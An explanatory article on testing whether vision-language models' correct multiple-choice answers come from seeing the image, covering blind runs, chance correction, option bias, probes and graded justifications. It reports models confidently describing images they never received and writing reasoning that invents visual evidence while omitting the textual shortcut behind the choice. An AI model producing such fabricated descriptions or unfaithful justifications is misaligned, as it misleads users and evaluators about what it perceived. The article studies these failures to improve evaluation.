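# Checking Whether Correct Multiple-Choice Answers from Vision-Language Models Come from Seeing the Image

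## What a correct multiple-choice answer can and cannot show

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Most current models combine an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, with a language model, which processes those numbers together with the text of the prompt and writes a reply. Developers usually train the language model on a very large amount of text before connecting it to the encoder. The combined system therefore contains a lot of information about what the world usually looks like, independent of the picture it is given.

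Visual question answering is the task of answering a question about an image in words. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the general form of the task in *VQA*, with about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. They pointed out that a computer can mark the answers, because many are only a few words long or fit a closed list. Multiple-choice answers are even easier to mark. Each item has an image, a question, one correct option and several wrong ones (called distractors or decoys), so the computer only has to compare one letter with the answer key.

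In an invented example, a photograph shows a brown dog on a wooden jetty with a yellow tennis ball in its mouth. The question is "What is the dog holding in its mouth?" and the options are (A) a stick, (B) a shoe, (C) a yellow tennis ball and (D) a bone. A model that replies "C" earns the point however it arrived at that answer. The answer is grounded if the model chose it because it perceived the evidence in the image, here the ball in the dog's mouth. It is coincidentally correct if the model reached it by luck, from cues in the text, from memory or by misreading the image.

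Researchers noticed early that many questions could be answered correctly without the image. In the first large dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%, as Goyal, Khot and colleagues reported in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016). People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one. Systems trained on these questions learned the common answers. For yes/no questions, *Yin and Yang* (2015) paired similar clip-art scenes that had opposite answers. Goyal and colleagues extended this approach to photographs and all question types by having workers search for a similar image with a different answer to each question. The strongest existing system they tried fell from 60.4% on the original data to 54.2% on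 the balanced data. *Being Negative but Constructively* (2017) showed how badly designed wrong options affected results on Visual7W, a popular multiple-choice dataset. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) described a system that was given only the answer options on that dataset and still rivalled systems given the question and the image.

### Routes to the right letter

A model that took nothing from the photograph or the text would still land on C one time in four.

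The options themselves can be an even better clue. C is the only one that mentions a colour, and a model could choose it just because it has learned that test writers describe the correct answer more carefully. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *See or Recall*, found a real case in a chart-reading test. They removed the chart and every mention of the topic, leaving only the question "What was the value range?" and four numerical ranges. GPT-4o still chose correctly in 90% of runs. It explained that the option it picked combined two of the others and so covered the whole spread.

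Options can also give away the answer when combined with the image. If the tennis ball is the only one of the four objects in the photograph, a model can match the options to the image without using the question. Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025), in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, gave models the image or video and the options without the question, across six benchmarks, and recorded a mean accuracy of 51.57%, against 61.11% with the question included. Such a case is awkward to classify because the model has used the image, but would also have answered "C" if the ball had been lying on the planks beside the dog.

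A model can also answer correctly from general knowledge. Without seeing the photograph, it could reason that dogs carry balls more often than shoes. *MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a science question about how a falcon catches its prey, which anyone who knows falcons can answer without the picture. Checking that the image contains the evidence isn't enough either. In an example from *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the picture clearly shows the colour of a sidewalk, but the wording of the question and options also strongly favours "gray".

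A model may also answer correctly because it memorised the answer in training, which could happen if the photograph, question and key were on a public website when the developer gathered training data. Huang and colleagues note that benchmark builders and the people who assemble training sets both draw on textbooks and online teaching material. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model was trained on a particular item, because companies keep the training data of their closed models private. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, therefore do not infer memorisation from a high score without conclusive proof.

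Misreading the image is the least obvious route to a correct answer, because the model does use the image. Suppose a round yellow buoy floats in the water just behind the dog's head. The model mistakes the buoy for a ball, misses what is in the dog's mouth, and answers "C". With only four options, many wrong readings lead to the same letter. A model that saw a lemon would probably pick C as well, since nothing else on the list is round and yellow. Huang and colleagues describe a model that gave the correct size of an angle in a figure but could not identify which angle it was. In *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) describe another that judged a banana ripe and then called it green.

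Finally, the model may detect the ball in the dog's mouth and choose C because of it. In practice the routes mix, so a model might detect a small, round object near the dog's jaws and identify it as a ball partly because dogs often carry balls.

### How much of a score is luck

Pure chance is the one route with a simple formula. Let p be the share of items the model can answer and k the number of options. The model gets all of the first group right. On the remaining share, 1 − p, it guesses and hits the correct option one time in k:

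accuracy = p + (1 − p)/k

Rearranging gives p = (k × accuracy − 1)/(k − 1). A model that scores 60% on four-option items therefore has p = (4 × 0.60 − 1)/3 = 46.7%. The other 13.3 points come from lucky guesses, which make up 22% of its correct answers (13.3/60). Chernoff (1962), in *The Scoring of Multiple Choice Questionnaires*, gave the same relation in different notation and proposed that a correct answer earn only the fraction of a point that knowledge explains, which here is 78%.

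School examiners call the same correction formula scoring. They subtract the number of wrong answers divided by k − 1 from the number of right answers. For 60 right answers on a hundred four-option items, 60 − 40/3 again gives 46.7. In *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, Frary (1988) warns against reading the result as the score a person would have had without guessing. The formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess evenly among all the options, which Frary calls simplistic because people often rule out an option or two first. Models do this too. On the dog item, a model that rules out the shoe and the bone as unlikely has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the two remaining options.

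The effect on the estimate is large. If a model scores 60% on four-option items, and rules out the same number of wrong options on every item it cannot answer, the same algebra gives:

| Wrong options ruled out before guessing | Chance that a guess is right | Share the model can answer (p) | Share of correct answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 46.7% | 22% |
| One | 33.3% | 40% | 33% |
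| Two | 50% | 20% | 67% |

The standard formula can also underestimate p, because a model that doesn't know the answer will be right less than one time in four when a wrong option is especially tempting.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) measures how much elimination contributes to accuracy by pooling the options of several questions. Pooling five questions with four options each, for instance, gives each question twenty candidates. A model that recognises the tennis ball will still answer correctly, provided no other option in the pool also answers the question, but a model that chose C as the least implausible of four may now prefer an answer from another question. The paper calls the resulting drop in accuracy the "elimination credit".

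Models also choose some answer letters more often than others. The system in *PageRecall* (2026), which answers questions from scientific literature, chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times over 50 questions, although the correct letters were probably spread about evenly. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports an extreme case from BedBench, its set of tasks about objects built from coloured blocks. In one control, the correct option was always third, and the model Gemma4-31B scored 100% without the images by choosing the third option every time.

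Shuffling the options controls for a model's preference for certain letters, but not for clues in the options' wording. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions without images, shows how to separate the two. The model sees only the options, and the correct one is placed in each of the four positions in turn. If the model ignores what the options say, its accuracy when the correct option is in position A equals the rate at which it picks A. The same is true for B, C and D, so the four accuracies must add up to 100%. A higher total means that the content of the options is helping the model pick the correct one.

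For strong recent models, the content of the options may well matter more than their position. When Piercy and colleagues shuffled the options on six video benchmarks, Gemini 3.6 Flash's score changed by no more than 1.3 points on any of them. But shuffling can miss a model's preference for one letter, because that preference barely affects the total score when the correct answers are already spread evenly over the letters.

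Asking the same question many times has a similar limit. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model guessing at random among five options will be right ten times out of ten about once in ten million attempts. But a model that picks the correct option, C, because it mentions a colour will pick it all ten times, and the formula would count that item as one the model "can answer". So p covers everything the model reliably gets right, whether from the image, the wording or memory, and even a perfect correction for luck would not show what share of answers are grounded in the image.

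### Three claims about perception

When someone says a model "saw" the ball, they may mean that it can perceive a ball in a dog's mouth, that it did perceive this one when it answered, or that its answer depended on the ball. Each claim needs different evidence.

Follow-up tasks on the same image, such as naming an object, marking its position or describing the scene, give the most direct evidence of what the model can perceive. Success makes it more plausible that the model also perceived the object when it first answered, but doesn't prove it, because the follow-up can direct the model to something it had missed. For example, a question about a dog's mouth can lead the model to notice a ball there.

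The evidence about what happened while the model produced its original answer is indirect. One source is the model's justification, meaning any text it generates to support its choice. Another is a probe, a small program that researchers train to read a property, such as the number of legs on an animal, from the model's internal numbers.

To find out whether the answer depended on the ball, the tester has to change the ball. The tester can put a shoe in the dog's mouth instead, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model switches to B. A blind run, in which the tester asks the same questions without the images, gives weaker evidence about dependence. A correct answer without the photograph shows that the model did not need it, but, as Li and colleagues stress, does not establish that the model relied on recall when the photograph was there.

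Experiments show that a model can answer correctly without relying on what the image shows. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changed the correct count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, answered 138 of the unedited images correctly. After the edit, it gave the same answer in 131 of those 138 cases. The visible number of legs (or whatever the item asked about) had therefore not decided its correct answers to those 131 unedited images. The pictures were chosen to clash with a familiar number, so the proportion will not carry over to ordinary items.

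In about half the cases where the model gave the familiar number, a probe found strong signs of the true count partway through the model's processing, so not all of these failures came from missing the edit. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) distinguishes visual-representation failures, in which the evidence never enters the model's internal representation, from visual-utilization failures, in which the evidence is there but does not shape the answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) gives an example of a visual-utilization failure, in which models answer "yellow" for a blue banana although their internal states encode "blue" almost as strongly as when they answer correctly.

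It is debatable how far a probe's success counts as the model's own perception. On BedBench, a probe recovered the exact number of blocks of each colour for 65.0% of objects from the image data entering the language part of Qwen3.5-27B, while the model's own answers were exactly right for 3.0%. The information was present in the sense that a purpose-built probe could extract it, but the model could hardly ever report it. For an answer to be grounded, the evidence must be present and must also be the reason for the model's choice.

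An answer can also depend on the wrong part of the image. Painting out the buoy may well change the answer of the model that mistook it for a ball, which would show that the model used the image. But if the dog has a shoe in its mouth and the buoy is still there, the model will still answer "C", because it is relying on the buoy rather than on what the dog is holding.

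## Finding out how many questions can be answered without the image

The tester first runs the test normally, then does a blind run, sending exactly the same prompts without the pictures and marking the replies with the same key. For the dog on the jetty, the model receives only the question about the dog's mouth and the four options. Any instruction to study the photograph stays in. The tester then does a second blind run, this time telling the model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess.

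### Scores without images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models of the time (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro) on six widely used benchmarks without any images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks and was highest on the three medical ones. These are VQA-RAD (yes/no questions about radiology images), MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level questions with clinical pictures). The general benchmarks are MMMU-Pro, which spans 30 academic subjects, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME, which have questions about videos.

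Some of these benchmarks had already been filtered to remove questions that don't need the image. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) revised an older test, MMMU, and filtered out questions that language models without vision could answer, either because the picture was irrelevant or because the options contained shortcuts. Yet the three models for which Asadi and colleagues give item counts still got between 44.6% and 49.6% of the revised test right without images.

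These filters may miss questions because of how the blind prompt is worded. Benchmark builders, including those of MicroVQA, commonly tell the model that there is no image and ask it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues added such an instruction for GPT-5.1, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. The model did better with the unchanged prompt in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, while a model that isn't told behaves as if it had an image and draws on patterns it would not otherwise use. The scores fit that explanation but don't confirm it, because the added instruction also asked the model to explain its choice in writing. Whatever the cause, a tester who uses only the guessing instruction will probably undercount the questions that a model can answer without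 the image.

Other small changes to the prompt matter too. Gemini-3-Pro scored higher without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn the structure of public benchmarks in training. Their main prompts named the benchmark both with and without images, so the comparison is fair, but a different prompt would probably give different scores. Models also noticed the missing image more often in the companies' consumer apps than through the programming interfaces that researchers normally use, though adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed the difference.

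The models' written answers in these blind runs matter as much as their scores. Asadi and colleagues use the word "mirage" for a confident description of an image that the model never received. To measure how often this happens, they assembled 200 open questions about absent images and had GPT-5 check whether each reply mentioned that the image was missing or expressed any doubt. The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When given a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most produced them 90–100% of the time. Asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and both listed structures as evidence. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate it had never been shown.

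The same thing happened in the chain-of-thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. In blind runs on the benchmarks, the models often described an image in which their chosen option would be correct, without mentioning the textual shortcut that might have led them to it. A model without the dog photograph might write that it can see something round and yellow between the dog's teeth, and then choose C. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and the ones that models wrote with the image. They based this on reading the text, not on an experiment in which judges tried to tell the two apart, but their examples show that a model can write a detailed visual description without receiving an image.

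They also tested how well a model can score on a benchmark after training only on its text. ReXVQA is a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers, without the X-rays. On test questions not used in training, it outscored all the much larger vision-language models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations of findings in X-rays it had never received.

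This result shows that a large share of ReXVQA's answers can be predicted from its wording. It does not show that the larger models used the same clues, because they had not been trained in this way on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions. We can also infer little from it about the radiologists, who had no such training and presumably answered by reading the X-rays.

### Subtracting chance

Asadi and colleagues divide accuracy without images by accuracy with images and call the result the mirage score. This ratio can be misleading because both accuracies include lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random both with and without the images has a ratio of 1, although it has learned nothing from the text. On a yes/no test, a model that answers perfectly with the images and guesses at random without them still has a ratio of 0.5.

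The correction is to subtract the chance score from both numbers before dividing. MicroVQA has five options, so chance is 20%. GPT-5.1 got 456 of its 1,042 questions right without images, or 43.8%, and scored 61.5% with them:

uncorrected ratio = 43.8/61.5 = 0.71

corrected ratio = (43.8 − 20)/(61.5 − 20) = 23.8/41.5 = 0.57

This is the same as applying the guessing formula to each score and dividing the results, so it inherits the assumption that a model guesses evenly when it doesn't know. The same calculation for the two benchmarks with five options gives:

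| Benchmark | Model | Right without images | Right with images | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
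| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Gemini-3-Pro has the best scores with images and the worst without them. It may depend on the images more than the other two models. It may also have declined to answer more often when the image was missing. Refusals would count as wrong answers, so a tester should record them separately.

These figures also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that in every case a model's accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. For Gemini-3-Pro, the images added 36.7 points to a score without images of 32.1% on MicroVQA, and 39.9 points to 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM. On VQA-RAD, the claim would hold for almost any model, because random guessing already scores 50% on yes/no questions and the images can add at most 50 points.

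The correction for MMMU-Pro depends on which version of the test the models took. Asadi and colleagues describe it as having four options per question, like the original MMMU. However, MMMU-Pro's revised questions come in two versions, one with four options and one with up to ten. GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images and 76.0% with them. Its corrected ratio is 0.45 if chance is 25%, but 0.57 if every question had ten options and chance was 10%.

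Even a corrected ratio compares only totals, which cannot show whether the model got the same questions right both times. GPT-5.1 could have the same two scores on MicroVQA whether 71% or 9% of its correct answers with images were also correct without them. The tester therefore has to compare the runs question by question.

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o on three sets of questions about charts, once with the chart and once without it. They sorted the questions by whether GPT-4o answered correctly in both runs, only with the chart, only without it, or in neither.

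| Chart test | Right with the chart | Right only with the chart | Right in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAT (53 questions) | 67.9% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| VILA (1,103 questions) | 67.8% | 21.2% | 46.6% |
| ChartQA (1,250 questions) | 84.5% | 68.5% | 16.0% |

GPT-4o scores nearly the same on VLAT and VILA, but it could answer many more of the VILA questions without the chart. ChartQA's questions appear much harder to answer without the chart than those in either test, partly because they ask for a short answer, such as a number, instead of offering options. A model without the chart is unlikely to guess an exact number.

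### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a way of repairing existing benchmarks, which they call B-Clean. Each model in a comparison does a blind run, and the tester deletes every question that at least one of them got right. The models then take what is left of the test with the images. The tester can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions and the benchmark's training set, and delete whatever that model gets right. Asadi and colleagues left out this optional step when they applied B-Clean to three benchmarks, and the filter still removed about three quarters of the questions:

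| Benchmark | Questions kept | Removed | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini-2.5-Pro, before and after | Gemini-3-Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 77.0% | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 74.3% | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 75.3% | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |

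Lucky guesses account for a good part of this loss. When three models guess independently among five options, the probability that all three miss is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the filter would delete the other 49% of the questions even if the text held no clues. It removed 77% of MicroVQA, well above 49%, so many of the questions were answerable from the text.

If some questions could be answered from the text by at least one model, and all three models guessed at random on the rest, a total loss of 77% means that roughly 55% of the questions were answerable from the text and another 22% were removed because of lucky guesses. On these assumptions, the filter removed almost half of the questions that did need the image. The true share is probably smaller, because models tend to make the same wrong guesses. Adding more models makes the problem worse, and ten random guessers would remove 89%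 of a five-option test.

The filter also changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place on both, while Gemini-3-Pro stayed first. On MedXpertQA-MM, the gap between the two went from 0.4 points to 2.0 points in the other direction, which is well within the sampling error for 514 questions. The change on MMMU-Pro is harder to attribute to sampling error, since GPT-5.1 went from 8 points ahead of Gemini-2.5-Pro to about 1 point behind.

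On the filtered version of MicroVQA, all three models scored close to the 20% that guessing would give. The filter kept only questions that every model had answered wrongly without the image, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. A score near 20% therefore doesn't show that the models cannot read microscope images. The filter is also more likely to keep questions whose wording points towards a wrong option, and questions with a mistake in the answer key. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are only good for comparing the models used in the filtering.

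Repeating the blind run would prevent many deletions caused by lucky guesses. A tester could ask each question five times, shuffle the options each time, and delete it only if a model gets it right at least four times. A random guesser would do that on 0.7% of five-option questions, so three random guessers would remove about 2% of the test, instead of the 49% they would remove with a single run each. The drawback is that the rule keeps most questions on which a model can rule out all but two options, because guessing between two options succeeds at least four times out of five only 19% of the time. The rule also doesn't distinguish a useful clue from a groundless preference for wording that happens to match the answer key.

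The alternative is to write questions that depend on seeing the image. For *PerceptionBench*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined leading models' responses on 42 existing benchmarks and looked for the first error in each response. They sorted the perception errors into ten basic abilities and wrote 3,000 questions with short, unambiguous answers. Each question is meant to test one ability and to require little reasoning or outside knowledge. None of the sixteen models they tested reached 60%.

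Models with similar total scores on PerceptionBench can have very different strengths. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reproduces leaderboard scores from September 2026, in which GPT-5.6-Sol got 76.7% of the questions about location right but 54.9% of those about reading text. Seed-2.1-Pro got 50.0% of the location questions and 66.7% of the reading questions right.

Blind scores can vary by question type too, so a tester should report them separately for each type. In the coloured-block benchmark described earlier, three models given no images always answered "3" when asked for the number of visible floors, and scored 43%. On another type of question they always answered "0" and scored 51%. For questions like these, the right baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer, which can be far higher than the score from guessing uniformly at random.

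### Shuffling the options and asking again

The order of the options can raise a score whether or not the model has the image. In the coloured-block benchmark, twelve open-weight models answered a question about the total number of blocks in an object in two formats. In the first they wrote the number themselves, and in the second they chose from five options, of which the third was always correct. Their accuracy was 39 points higher on average in the second format, and one model gained 57.8 points. Only part of this gain comes from the fixed order, because having five numbers to choose from also helps. To isolate the effect of order, the tester would have to compare the fixed list with a shuffled one.

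Moving the correct option through every position, as in the options-only check on legal questions, is more thorough than shuffling the options once. On the dog question, a model that always picks the third option gets one of the four runs right, and a model that guesses at random has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four right.

Testers should also repeat the question unchanged, because models often answer identical requests differently. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 73.0% over five identical runs, with 7 points between the best run and the worst. It attributes this to the reasoning the model samples before each answer, which varies even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 16% and 37% of the 43 video clips received different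 yes/no labels in different runs, depending on the set-up. The changes were concentrated in borderline cases, so clearer questions would probably give steadier answers.

The effect can be large on difficult images. In *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of images from the life sciences, each model tried every task three times. The best model got about 40% of the tasks right at least once, but no model got 17% right all three times. That model therefore failed at least once on more than half of the tasks it solved. Newer models are much more consistent. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a later implementation of the benchmark, found that Gemini 4 Carbon got 103 of 161 tasks (64%) right all three times. Artificial Analysis gave the models tools for running code and inspecting the images, so better perception may not fully explain the improvement.

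A correct answer that doesn't recur may have been a lucky guess, or it may reflect weak perception, as when the ball is so small in the photograph that the model detects it only sometimes. Treating every unstable answer as a failure would therefore produce false fails in some cases where the model did perceive something.

A clue in the wording can also lead a model to give the same correct answer repeatedly, so repeating a question is more informative when the tester does it both with and without the image. If the model chooses the tennis ball ten times out of ten with the photograph and three times out of ten without it, the photograph almost certainly made the difference. If it chooses the ball nine times out of ten without the photograph, the text is nearly enough to produce the answer, and a perfect score with the photograph is little evidence that the model used the image.

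### How the model answers when the image is there

Suppose the model nearly always answers the dog question correctly without the photograph. Given the photograph, it may still rely on the wording, or it may see the ball and answer from that. B-Clean deletes the question in either case. This is a reasonable way to clean up a benchmark, but treating the deletion as a verdict on the model's answer would be a false fail whenever the model did see the ball.

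A blind run can also lead to a false pass, in which a model gets credit for perceiving something it did not. A model might fail without the photograph, then choose C when shown it because it mistakes the yellow buoy for a ball. That model has used the image but has not perceived what the dog is holding, and the blind run gives no way to tell it from a model that has.

Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing whole responses, as well as scores, with and without the image. They say a system whose output does not change meaningfully without the image is by definition not basing its reasoning on the image. That seems too strong for easy questions, because a model that sees a dog with a tennis ball and a model that invents the most likely dog picture could well write the same sentence.

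Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked inside models for signs of mirages while the image was present. They think two processes may cause the same behaviour. In what they call textual bias, the model picks the tennis ball from the wording and forms no picture of the scene. In what they call a spurious image, it builds an internal representation of a dog with a ball and answers as if that were the photograph. Rewriting the text to repair a benchmark would remove the clues that cause textual bias, but might do little about spurious images.

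To look for these processes, Ben-Levi and colleagues needed examples of answers with and without a mirage. They labelled a model's answer with the image as mirage-like if it gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as non-mirage-like if its reply without the image was that it could not answer or was unsure. They also had another model reword each question four times without changing its meaning, and looked for questions where one wording produced a mirage-like answer and another did not. This gave pairs of answers about the same image and nearly the same question.

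They then trained probes on the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, to distinguish the two kinds of answer. On pairs from VQA-RAD, a simple probe that used one answer at a time was right in 75% of cases for the first model and 72% for the second, where guessing would give 50%. A probe that used the difference between the two answers in a pair reached 97.4% and 96.0%. On MedXpertQA, whose questions contain much more text, the same kind of probe reached only 71.0% and 76.2%. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this as a hint that spurious images are more common when the text gives little information. They present the two processes as a hypothesis and leave it to later work to test whether the internal signals cause the answers.

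The labels are the weak point because they can count a grounded answer as mirage-like. This happens when a model sees the tennis ball in the photograph but would have given the same answer without the photograph. The probes may therefore be detecting which questions the model will answer without the image, rather than whether it used the image.

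## Asking the model to justify its choice, and grading what it says

When the model has the photograph, the tester can ask why it chose C and compare its reasons with what the photograph shows. If the model writes that the dog has a yellow tennis ball between its teeth, anyone with the photograph can check the claim. A justification is accurate if its statements about the image are true, but accuracy alone does not show that the answer is grounded. Models write equally fluent descriptions of images they never received, and even an accurate justification may not be the reason the model chose C.

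### Setting up the request

The tester first decides whether the model gives its reasons before or after its answer. If the reasons come first, writing them may change the answer, so the tester could be checking different answers from the ones originally scored. The change may be small. Qian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *PRISM-Bench*, tried both orders on visual puzzles and found only marginal differences in accuracy, although models that reasoned first sometimes ran out of space before answering.

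Asking for a justification after the answer leaves the original choice unchanged, but the model then has to justify a letter it has already chosen. Models can write convincing justifications even for wrong answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini justify 180 of its own answers, 96 of them wrong. Its justifications made other models more likely to accept the wrong answers. Asking afterwards, in the same conversation, is still usually the better way to check an existing score. If the model already wrote a chain-of-thought during the test, the tester can grade that.

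The next choice is whether to ask for free text or fixed sections. Free text lets the model select what to mention, but it often mixes descriptions of the image with inferences. Separate sections for description and reasoning make the claims about the image easy to find. They also require the model to describe details it might not otherwise have detected or used.

Wang and Zang (2025), in *RPTS*, wanted a stricter format in which each step lists its premises and then its conclusion. Open models could not follow it, so Wang and Zang let them reason freely and had GPT-4 rewrite their reasoning in that format. But the rewriting may improve a bad argument or damage a good one.

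Experts are the obvious choice to grade justifications about medical images, but their time is expensive. The alternative is a model judge, a second model that grades the justification.

### Four combinations of answer and justification

Either the answer or the justification can be wrong without the other:

| Answer | Justification | What the model might write | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
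| Right (C) | Accurate | The dog has a yellow ball in its mouth. | It perceived the ball. |
| Right (C) | Inaccurate | The dog's mouth is empty, but its ball is floating behind it. | It misread the image and was lucky. |
| Wrong (A) | Accurate | The dog has a round yellow object in its mouth. | It perceived the ball but made a mistake afterwards. |
| Wrong (D) | Inaccurate | The dog is chewing something long and white. | It misperceived the ball. |

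The main purpose of this test is to find right answers with inaccurate justifications, but an inaccurate justification does not prove that the answer was right by coincidence. *GRACE* (2026), a study of language models reasoning about written documents, found that 49.5% of reasoning chains with at least one step unsupported by the document still reached the right answer. Sometimes the model had filled a gap with a memorised fact that happened to fit. In other cases it made a mistake, partly recognised it and corrected its conclusion in a later step. With an image, a chain that corrects itself in this way could easily lead to an answer based on what the image shows, so a grader should check whether the conclusion still depends on the false statement.

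Models can also detect something and then describe it badly. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) tests models on pairs of images with several differences. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% for detecting the differences but only 58.3% for how well its reasoning matched the images. Failing every answer it explained inaccurately would probably fail many that did come from seeing the image.

Wrong answers with accurate justifications are common too. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) tested models on maths problems that require reading the figure. Vision-SR1-7B stated 74.6% of the facts it needed from the figures, but used only 49.4% of those stated facts correctly in its working, and got 41.8% of the answers right. Its score understates what it can perceive, and a tester who reads only the justifications of right answers would miss this.

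A tester can also recalculate the score without the right answers that had poor justifications. Wang and Zang did this for 390 problems in which a model had to agree or disagree with a statement, using both images and text. They scored each step of the justification from 0 to 1 and took a weighted average. Steps drawn directly from the evidence had a weight of 1, and each later level had 0.9 times the weight of the one before. They then removed right answers whose average was below 0.5. In English, Llava-Next-7B's score fell from 62% to 32%, while GPT-4o's fell from 86% to 84%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

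The small drop for GPT-4o is hard to interpret. If it guessed evenly between agreeing and disagreeing whenever it did not know, its 14% wrong answers would imply that about another 14% were right by luck, but the filter removed only 2 points. Perhaps GPT-4o rarely guessed and its errors were confident mistakes. The filter could also have missed lucky answers because it averages the scores of the steps. A chain with four perfect steps and one completely false one scores about 0.8 and passes easily, even if the false step is about what the dog is holding.

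### Physicians' grades of GPT-4V's justifications

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, had physicians grade the justifications of GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model that accepted images. They used 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) quiz that shows readers a clinical image and gives them five answer options. They told the model to be concise and to respond in three sections, first describing the image, then recalling relevant medical knowledge, and finally reasoning step by step to an answer.

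Nine physicians each graded the questions in their own specialty and had the journal's official answers and explanations for reference. They marked each section as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

GPT-4V chose the right option on 169 questions, or 81.6%. The physicians scored 77.8% when they answered without looking anything up, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 60 of GPT-4V's 169 right answers, or 35.5%, had a flaw in at least one section. Most of the flaws were in the descriptions of the images:

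| Section | Right answers with a flaw in this section | Agreement between two physicians (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Image comprehension | 27.2% | 0.470 |
| Recall of medical knowledge | 8.9% | 0.562 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% | 0.698 |

The 35.5% figure does not measure the share of correct answers that were coincidental, because it appears to include sections marked partially correct. That label covered missing details and minor inaccuracies as well as more serious gaps in reasoning, and some details may be missing because the model was told to be concise. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis from several pieces of evidence, but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease. This is an error about the image, but the model may still have used the image to reach the diagnosis.

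The physicians also disagreed about what counted as a flaw. Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose each physician marks three quarters of the image descriptions correct and the rest flawed. Two physicians who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A kappa of 0.470 would then mean that they agreed on about 80% of the descriptions and disagreed on about 20%, which is not much less than the 27.2% of descriptions with flaws. The estimate of kappa is rough because it comes from only 34 internal medicine cases. On the same assumptions, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.8.

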